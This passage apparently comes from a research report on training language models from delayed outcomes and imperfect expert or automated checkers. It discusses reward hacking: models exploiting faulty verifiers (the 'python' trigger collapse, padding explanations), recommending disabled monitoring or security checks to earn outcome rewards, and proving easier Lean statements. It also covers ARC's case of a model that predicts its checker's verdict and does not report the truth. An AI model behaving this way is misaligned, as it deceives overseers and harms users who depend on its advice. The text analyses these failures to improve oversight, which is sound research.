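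A simulated outcome is only a substitute for a real one. Even the people in the study dealt with an invented shop and requirements the researchers had assigned them. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant gains nothing by distorting the simulator's predictions, because the simulator can work without seeing what the assistant said. But the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the company's simulator predicts success for the same nonexistent configuration options that its raters believe in, hindsight feedback will reward the same wrong answers. In the shopping task, a weaker simulator did little harm, lowering true utility from +0.18 to +0.12.

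Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a rater misses by seeing only N steps ahead. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the rater misses at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference in value. With γ at 0.9 per day, three weeks of hindsight leaves out at most 10%. The bound depends on later harm mattering less, but if a recovery procedure silently breaks a customer's backups, the customer may discover this a year later and care just as much.

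### Questions that events answer

Forecasting questions have real outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model reads news headlines from before a chosen date and gives a probability p. When the event resolves, y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the reward is

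R = −(p − y)²

The average of (p − y)² is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The reward encourages honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, answering 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, while answering 0.9 gives 0.25.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation caused trouble here too, as it did for penalties in Li and colleagues' coding experiments. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the policy gives two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so it is worse on average. But in a group of two, the division turns any difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The forecast of 1 then has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when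 Turtel and colleagues left out the division.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on questions that a program wrote from news articles. The delay between forecast and outcome ranged from days to several weeks. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, which also encourages honest forecasts.

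| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 from a program | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price, 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 from a program | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Untrained model with 235 billion parameters, 0.211 |

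The score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question, so training may not explain all of that improvement. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind both studies, also built the software that wrote the questions, so independent replication is desirable.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) used over 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let the model search the web for evidence published before a cutoff. On 265 questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, with the trained model costing about 5% as much. The difference in scores is probably too small to rank them. If the scale is the same as in the earlier studies, both did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

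In *Future-as-Label*, another language model used later news to determine what had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so Turtel and colleagues conclude that its mistakes only add noise. That seems too optimistic, because mistakes that don't depend on the forecasts can still be biased. If the labeling model tends to record that an event didn't happen whenever news coverage is thin, the forecaster will learn to answer "no" about obscure events.

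The events were already over when training began, so nobody had to wait for these outcomes. A forecast doesn't change the event, so one resolved question can be used to grade any number of forecasts from any later model. But the company's outcomes depend on the answer the customer followed. A record that a server recovered last March is evidence about the answer given then, but not direct evidence of what would have happened after a different answer.

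The forecasting models also received an outcome for every training question and no approval signal. The results are good evidence that models can learn from outcomes, but they don't show that a few outcomes can correct a reward based mostly on approval.

### Outcomes on record for only a few cases

Sometimes the outcome has already happened, but finding it in the records takes a lot of work. In *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues wanted to use hospital records to learn which sequence of treatments suits each patient with inflammatory bowel disease. Often the only clear record of whether a patient responded is in the doctors' notes, which someone has to read. The researchers therefore had true outcomes for a small group of patients. For the rest they had *surrogates*, which are recorded signs that predict the outcome imperfectly, such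 as a diagnostic code or a mention of a relevant medical term.

Their method first learns from the small group to predict outcomes from surrogates. It then corrects the predictions so that their errors average out across the patient features used to choose treatments. This step is similar to the statistical corrections for cheap judges. Finally, the method uses the predicted outcomes to estimate the value of each treatment for the patients without true outcomes. The surrogates help fill in missing outcomes, but the resulting treatment rule doesn't use them.

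Sonabend-W and colleagues tested this in simulations with 135 labelled patients, whose true outcomes were known, and 1,272 unlabelled patients, similar to the numbers in their hospital data. The method's estimates varied less than estimates from the labelled patients alone and had similar or smaller bias.

This is closer to the company's problem than the experiments of Finn and colleagues, which did not use surrogates, as Sonabend-W and colleagues point out. But the hospital records were fixed, and no policy was being trained while doctors entered the codes, so nothing favoured treatments that led to good codes but bad outcomes. A policy that produced new cases during training could learn to exploit the surrogates it was trained against.

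### Laboratory measurements

A laboratory can produce outcomes on request, but each one requires an experiment. It is hard to find a publication from 2025 or 2026 that describes training a language model on new laboratory measurements as they arrived and reports how many were used and how long each took. Two recent papers come close.

*Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) concerns xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that move by themselves. The researchers wanted to turn a written instruction into an electrical pulse that makes the cells behave as asked. Each training example needs an instruction, a pulse and a recording of what the cells did. The researchers used recordings that a laboratory had made for other purposes, which avoided the cost of new experiments but limited them to the pulses already tried. They also tested whether a language model could score the recordings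 in place of hand-made labels, and compared its scores with independent measurements.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) trains a policy to choose which genes to test next in a CRISPR screen, based on earlier results. In these screens, researchers alter many genes to find the few that have a desired effect. General-purpose language models given the same results also used them, since they all did worse when the researchers withheld the labels showing which genes had worked. The trained policy still outperformed these models.

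### Why waiting costs more than time

Most customers never report what happened. Suppose 30% of customers who receive a wrong answer reopen the ticket, and 2% of those who receive a right one reopen it for unrelated reasons. Among the company's 9,000 approved answers, customers then reopen tickets for 54 of the 180 wrong ones and about 176 of the right ones. Less than a quarter of the reopened tickets involve a wrong answer, and the other 126 wrong answers look like successes. The company also can't weight each report by 1/ρ, as Moya and colleagues do with random checks, unless it knows how likely each customer was to report.

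Developers can't do much to get more training out of a small number of outcomes. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once in their 2025 forecasting study because repeating questions led to severe overfitting. If a developer waited a month for outcomes before each update, the 40 training steps in Li and colleagues' experiments would take more than three years.

Outcomes also depend on luck. A good procedure can fail because a disk breaks the same evening, or a fault can clear by itself and make a bad procedure appear to work. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, prove that when such noise reverses each right-or-wrong label independently with probability ε, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its size.

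The same factor determines how many outcomes the company needs to compare two versions of its model. Suppose one version gives correct answers 80% of the time and the other 90%. If luck reverses 20% of outcomes, the observed success rates are 68% and 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. The table gives the number of outcomes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

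| Outcomes that luck reverses | Observed success rates | Outcomes needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 10% | 74% and 82% | about 420 |
| 20% | 68% and 74% | about 890 |
| 40% | 56% and 58% | about 9,600 |

With 20% noise, the company needs more than four times as many outcomes as with perfect checks, and with 40% noise it needs nearly 50 times as many. Cheap outcomes may still be worth collecting, since 890 expert reviews at $200 each would cost $178,000. But if the outcomes are very noisy, each one has to cost much less than a review.

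Collecting more outcomes helps only if the errors don't push in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting labels on mathematics answers. When they reversed 20% of the labels at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. They then reversed the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The cosine between the expected update and the true one fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. At 31%, the expected update pointed slightly away from the true direction. A workaround that hides a fault for five weeks causes this kind of error for the company, because it looks successful in every one-month follow-up, however many customers the company asks.

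Even an accurately recorded outcome may not show which part of an answer caused it. If a customer runs six commands and the server recovers, the third command may have fixed it, or a colleague may have replaced a cable. Hard cases can also make good advice look bad. If the model recommends its most careful recovery procedure only for badly damaged servers, that procedure may have the worst success record. Sonabend-W and colleagues had to assume that their records contained everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

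Forecasting suffers less from this, because several forecasts of the same event are affected by the same luck and training can compare them. A customer normally follows only one answer. With a spare server, the company could recreate the same fault 16 times and try a different answer each time, to get a fair comparison within hours. This is a strong reason to prefer such tests wherever the spare server is realistic enough.

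### When the policy has moved on

By the time a delayed outcome arrives, the policy may no longer give the answer being checked. Developers can correct for this by weighting each outcome by how likely the new policy is to give that answer compared with the old one, but when the policy has changed a lot, most of the data then has little effect on training.

Suppose the old policy recommended a restart 90% of the time and a repair 10% of the time, and the new policy reverses these shares. In a sample of 1,000 old outcomes, the 900 restarts each get a weight of 1/9 and the 100 repairs each get a weight of 9. The weighted sample is about as informative as 123 outcomes from the new policy, by the usual formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw². If the new policy recommends something the old one never tried, there are no outcomes to weight.

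Wilson and colleagues measured a related effect in a 4-billion-parameter model. After 20 training steps, they labelled the current model's answers both by the majority vote of its own answers and by the majority vote of the original model. The two votes were almost equally accurate, correct on 35% and 33% of questions. But the current model's labels produced 98% of the useful update, meaning the part in the direction that true answers would have given, compared with only 63% for the original model's labels.

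The percentages come from majority-vote labels in one short training run, so the company can't use them to estimate how much it would lose by waiting a month for outcomes. An old model produced those labels for new answers, whereas a delayed outcome gives a true result for an old answer. The experiment does show that a label's accuracy isn't enough to predict how useful it will be to the current policy.

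### Rewarding results, however they come about

Rewarding a model for outcomes gives it an incentive to produce them by any means. If the company rewards the model when customers don't reopen their tickets, the model could advise customers to switch off the monitoring that would alert them to a fault. If the reward depends on whether a server starts, disabling its security checks may be the easiest way to earn it. Measuring the outcome better doesn't remove this incentive, because the server does start. The forecasting models had little opportunity to act on it because they could only state a probability.

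Instead of training the policy on outcomes, the company could use its old tickets to teach a reward model which kinds of advice worked. The reward model could then score new answers before anyone follows them, which would remove the wait for outcomes. Old outcomes could remain useful after the policy changed, because facts about servers apply to new answers too.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. Its policy proposes ways to improve a language model, but testing a proposal properly requires training a model. Instead, a second, fixed language model predicts how much each proposal would help from records of real experiments, and these predictions determine the policy's reward. Each evaluation takes one language model call instead of a training run. The policy could have earned high predictions by repeating earlier proposals, so the researchers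 ranked repeats below every valid proposal.

This doesn't answer the objection unless the judge also evaluates how the outcome was achieved. A judge that has only learned to predict reopened tickets will give a high score to advice to switch off the monitoring, because that advice does prevent reopened tickets. The company could use outcomes to improve the judge's predictions of an answer's effects and let engineers decide which effects are acceptable. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the rater considered both the conversation and the outcome, so a rater could in principle mark down a lie that happened to end well.

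The judge's score is also an inexpensive signal that the policy can learn to exploit, and the judge can learn to exploit its own reward during training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently exploited the reward and wrote incomplete reasoning, so the researchers trained it on examples of complete reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. The company would still need some fresh outcomes, kept out of the judge's training, to notice when its policy had learned to exploit the judge.

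## When experts cannot verify the answer

The company can test a recovery procedure on a spare server, but mathematicians have no such test for a new proof. Someone who knows the field has to follow the argument, and for a hard problem only a few people may be able to. Their checks are slow and expensive, and can be wrong in ways that nobody notices. However, if someone writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can confirm every step, which is an unusually strong check.

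### Errors in an answer key that experts wrote

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted to test AI models. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that outputs its answer, so grading needs no human judgement once the right answer is on file.

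On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The original totals and the percentages below are calculated from Epoch's counts.

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty questions, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of wrong answers in the key. Still, the writers had chosen the problems and knew the intended solutions, so checking their own answers should have been easier than judging a stranger's proof. If specialists make this many mistakes on their own problems, developers shouldn't treat specialists' verdicts on a model's original work as ground truth.

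A wrong answer in the key mostly makes the benchmark reject right answers, since a model will rarely make exactly the same mistake as the problem's author. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short news summary, reports that the correction raised models' scores and left their rankings broadly similar, which fits this explanation. An expert who reads a model's proof can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong argument, and a policy can learn to exploit that kind of error.

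### More proofs than mathematicians can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also released versions of many of the proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

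OpenAI's batch contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the results came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI acknowledged some results without a Lean version could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This figure matches the FrontierMath percentage by coincidence.

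OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae later credited outside experts.

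Three withdrawals out of 722 don't imply an error rate of 0.4%, because few people had had time to read the rest. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious.

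OpenAI's selection of results for publication could also make the error rate in the batch much higher than the model's error rate per attempt. If the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the 4,000 problems, and all of these proofs were selected, about 40 of the 372 families, or 11%, would be wrong.

If 42% of the families have a formal proof of their main result, about 216 do not. One expert spending a week on each of those would need more than four years to check results that took the model about three hours each.

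### What a formal proof establishes

A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language. The software checks that each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked, regardless of how confidently the proof is written. If it accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the software.

Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, holds that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a translator instead writes that for every such n there are numbers p and q for which, *if* p and q are both prime, then p + q = n. This is easy to prove by choosing p = 4. Because 4 isn't prime, the "if" condition is false, which makes the whole if-then statement true for any n. Lean would accept the proof, but it has no bearing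 on Goldbach's conjecture. Contradictory assumptions or a missing condition in a definition can cause the same problem.

Formalization therefore reduces the expert's task from following a long argument to reading a statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work. But if a model writes both the statement and the proof, and training rewards whatever Lean accepts, the model can earn approval with a valid proof of something easier than what people wanted.

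### Reporting the truth and predicting the checker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, described a general form of this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it. The system may have detected this even though the owners can't, so they want to train it to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

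The owners can train the model only on cases where they think they know the answer. A model could do well on these cases by reporting what the system itself has worked out, or by predicting what a person looking at the evidence would conclude. ARC called the first kind of model the *direct translator* and the second the *human simulator*. They give the same answers whenever the person is right and different answers when a thief has fooled the person but not the system.

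The same thing can happen when a model judges proofs. The table shows four kinds of proof and the verdicts of two readers.

| Proof | Truth | Hurried reader | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and clearly written | Correct | Accepts | Accepts |
| Gap hidden by confident writing | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| Sound but awkwardly written | Correct | Rejects | Accepts |
| Error too subtle for the expert | Wrong | Accepts | Accepts |

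Suppose the expert's verdict determines the reward. A model that predicts the hurried reader gets two of the four right by this standard, so the checks expose it. A model that always gives the correct answer gets three. It loses the point on the subtle error because it calls the proof wrong and the expert disagrees. A model that predicts the expert gets all four.

Checks by an expert can separate a hurried reader's approval from the expert's approval, but no number of them can separate the expert's approval from correctness. Suppose the expert misjudges one proof in 1,000. A truthful model and a model that predicts the expert's verdict will then disagree about ten times in 10,000 checks and about 100 times in 100,000, and each time the model that gives the false verdict will earn the higher reward. If the developers train only on proofs that the expert can judge correctly, the two models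 will never disagree during training, so they will earn the same reward.

ARC looked for a training method that would produce a truthful model even in the worst case. One method penalized complicated models, in the hope that reporting what the system has learned is simpler than simulating a person. But if a capable system represents the world in concepts very different from ours, translating them for people could be more complicated than simulating a person. ARC found a counterexample to each method it considered. These counterexamples show that training could produce a model that predicts its checker's answers, but they don't show that it usually will.

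### Experiments with systematic mistakes

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how a checker's mistakes affect training on problems where the correct answers were known. They trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO and a checker with a deliberate fault. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. The table gives accuracy on new problems and includes the collapse linked to the word "python" that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey.

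| Checker's fault | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
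| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Random mistakes mostly slowed them down. This fits the proof by Wilson and colleagues that random noise shrinks the average update without changing its direction. But a wrong answer containing "python" always earns 1, the same as a correct answer.

The faults involving "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because of the habits the words brought with them. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct reasoning. With "python", they wrote something that looked like computer code and followed it with an arbitrary number. To predict the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

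C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t

A* is the advantage an answer would have if the checker were always right. C(t) is positive if answers containing the trigger tend to be better than others, and negative if they tend to be worse. Common triggers with a negative C(t) tended to cause a collapse, while those with a positive C(t) tended to stop progress early. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) usually faded.

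The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to the final results. When the researchers narrowed the range of wrong answers it accepted to one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at first. But those mistakes all pushed the model in the same direction, and the final results got worse. An expert whose rare errors follow a pattern could therefore do more damage than one who errs more often.

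Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional true checks could compensate for a faulty checker. Using a perfect checker in every tenth step mostly restored progress in runs that would otherwise have stopped improving. With the "python" fault, this only slowed the collapse, and the model needed true checks in every second step to avoid it. Even every tenth step means 12,800 checks over 500 steps, or about $2.6 million at the company's price. The true checks helped because they were free of the fault, and checks by an expert who shared it would have corrected nothing.

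A more hopeful result was that the models no longer exploited the fault when "python" earned credit for a wrong answer only half the time. This suggests assigning checks at random among experts with different backgrounds, so that a mistake one expert would miss has a good chance of going to another. It wouldn't help with mistakes that all of them would miss.

### Checkers that overrate explanations

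In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain decisions in a setting where a program can compute the right explanation. The model is shown a request that an access-control system has allowed or blocked, and has to name which of the request's ten features, such as the user's role, mattered to the decision. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for the program to work out the right answer for each one.

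The true score combines precision P, the share of the named features that matter, with recall R, how fully the explanation covers the features that decide the case:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If three features matter and the model names those three and five others, P is 3/8, R is 1 and the score is 0.55. A *sufficiency* check tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so this explanation gets a perfect score despite the five extra features.

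The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact score and on several faulty versions of it. Where the table has two numbers, they come from two runs. The model's true score before training was 0.73.

| Reward used in training | Reward late in training | True score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency only | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
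| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Random mistakes about 15% of features | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| One rule missing from the checker | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model as judge | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Under the sufficiency and recall checks, the model learned to name more and more features. Its reward was nearly perfect, but its explanations became worse than before training. The checker with a missing rule gave low rewards but did no clear harm, because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

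Random mistakes did about as much damage here as the sufficiency check did, which qualifies the results on arithmetic. One reason may be that a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. But the developers would at least have seen from the low reward that something was wrong.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In the original runs, the model did about 0.22 points worse with the sufficiency check than with the exact score. In ten further runs on different hardware and software, some with another model, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10 points. The sufficiency check did worse in all ten, and the gap was clearly larger than the statistical noise in seven.

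Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a checker before training on it, by counting how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency check preferred the worse one 21% of the time. This is good advice where an exact score exists, but nobody can calculate this error rate for experts who judge proofs of unsolved problems, because that requires knowing which proofs are right.

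### Training where the checks are reliable

Developers could train a model only on tasks that people can check well, and rely on it to behave the same way on harder ones. A model that tells the truth and a model that predicts what experts will say earn equal rewards on the checkable tasks, so developers can only learn from experiments which behaviour carries over to the harder ones.

The best-known experiments, from 2023 and 2024, are fairly encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often answered hard ones about as well as models trained on hard questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on easier mathematics problems and successfully used them to score solutions to harder ones. The second result is closer to what mathematicians need,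 since the skill that carried over was judging solutions.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, rather than simply copying the weaker model's mistakes, when the training method reinforced its own confident answers. Results were much worse for predicting which chat answers people prefer. On that task, ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

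In all these studies, researchers already had the answers to the hard questions, so they could measure success. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than GPT-4 found a small model's errors. This matters because, as the "python" experiment shows, an easily learned mistake can take over training.

The newer evidence from Arunkumar and colleagues is less encouraging. They took models trained on invented access rules and tested them on unseen real ones. Training on the exact score brought no significant improvement, with scores of 0.740 and 0.745 compared with 0.728 for the original model. The results also show that a fault learned in training can carry over to a new task and look like an improvement. The model trained on sufficiency still named too many features, but it had the highest combined score, 0.779, because almost any feature it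 named was likely to matter under the real rules.

In mathematics, the tasks that are easy to check mostly have short answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached through flawed reasoning is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. A model trained on short-answer tasks can learn to find correct numbers without learning to write correct proofs.

### Helping the experts

Experts could also use models to find errors they would otherwise miss, since an error is often easier to confirm than to find. Finding one wrong sign in a long manuscript may take days, but if a model points to the line, an expert can often confirm the mistake in minutes. The debate experiments in sandwiching relied on the same idea, although the critics also learned to win with unsound objections.

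FrontierMath may be a successful example. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, describes the review behind the new version as AI-assisted. If that is right, models helped people find many errors that the original writers and reviewers had missed. However, FrontierMath problems have definite answers, so when a model gets a different one, the expert has something specific to investigate.

Research proofs are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but experts had found an error in one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

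A model's objections can be hard to interpret too. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results in the October batch. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, the model called the result a serious hallucination and advised against citing it without a full expert audit. That response doesn't settle whether the proof is wrong, and such an objection saves an expert time only if it identifies a step to examine.

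ARC's argument still applies when the expert has an assistant. In the table of four proofs, the assistant might help the expert reject some that contain a subtle error, so the truthful model would earn more. But a policy could learn to predict the expert and the assistant together, and it would still be rewarded for errors that got past both. Wentworth's objection that people end up rewarding what looks good to them is therefore weaker here, but it still applies.

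### Accepting only formal proofs

The strictest response is to reward or publish a result only if it has a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how OpenAI did this on a small scale in August 2026, when it released ten results with a Lean proof for each. The same rule would have held back more than half of October's main results. According to Infobae, Cornell University mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

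Formalization may be getting faster. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If that ratio were typical, formalization would add about a fifth to the time spent finding a result. One case can't show that the ratio is typical, and the October batch suggests that many proofs are harder to formalize or that OpenAI hadn't got to them yet.

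Experts would still have to read the statements. At an hour each, one person would need about nine weeks to compare 372 formal statements with the intended theorems, while reading all the proofs at a week each would take more than seven years. If nine weeks is still too long, developers can have experts check a random sample. Expert checks would suit this task because the expert needs to understand only what the theorem claims. A careful reader can spot a mistranslation like the one of Goldbach's conjecture even if they couldn't have found or followed the proof.

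Even a correct formal theorem may not be worth proving. Buzzard judged only seven of thirty manuscripts relevant, and Lean can't check relevance. If a developer rewards a model only for proofs that Lean accepts, training doesn't favor important theorems over trivial ones. Either people have to choose the problems, or the developer has to add another reward, which the model may learn to exploit.

This approach covers much less outside mathematics. The company could prove that a script never deletes files outside a certain folder, and such formal methods are useful for access rules like those Arunkumar and colleagues studied. But the company has no formal definition of advice that suits a customer's server. Someone would have to write one, and a procedure could satisfy it yet fail in a situation the writer hadn't considered.
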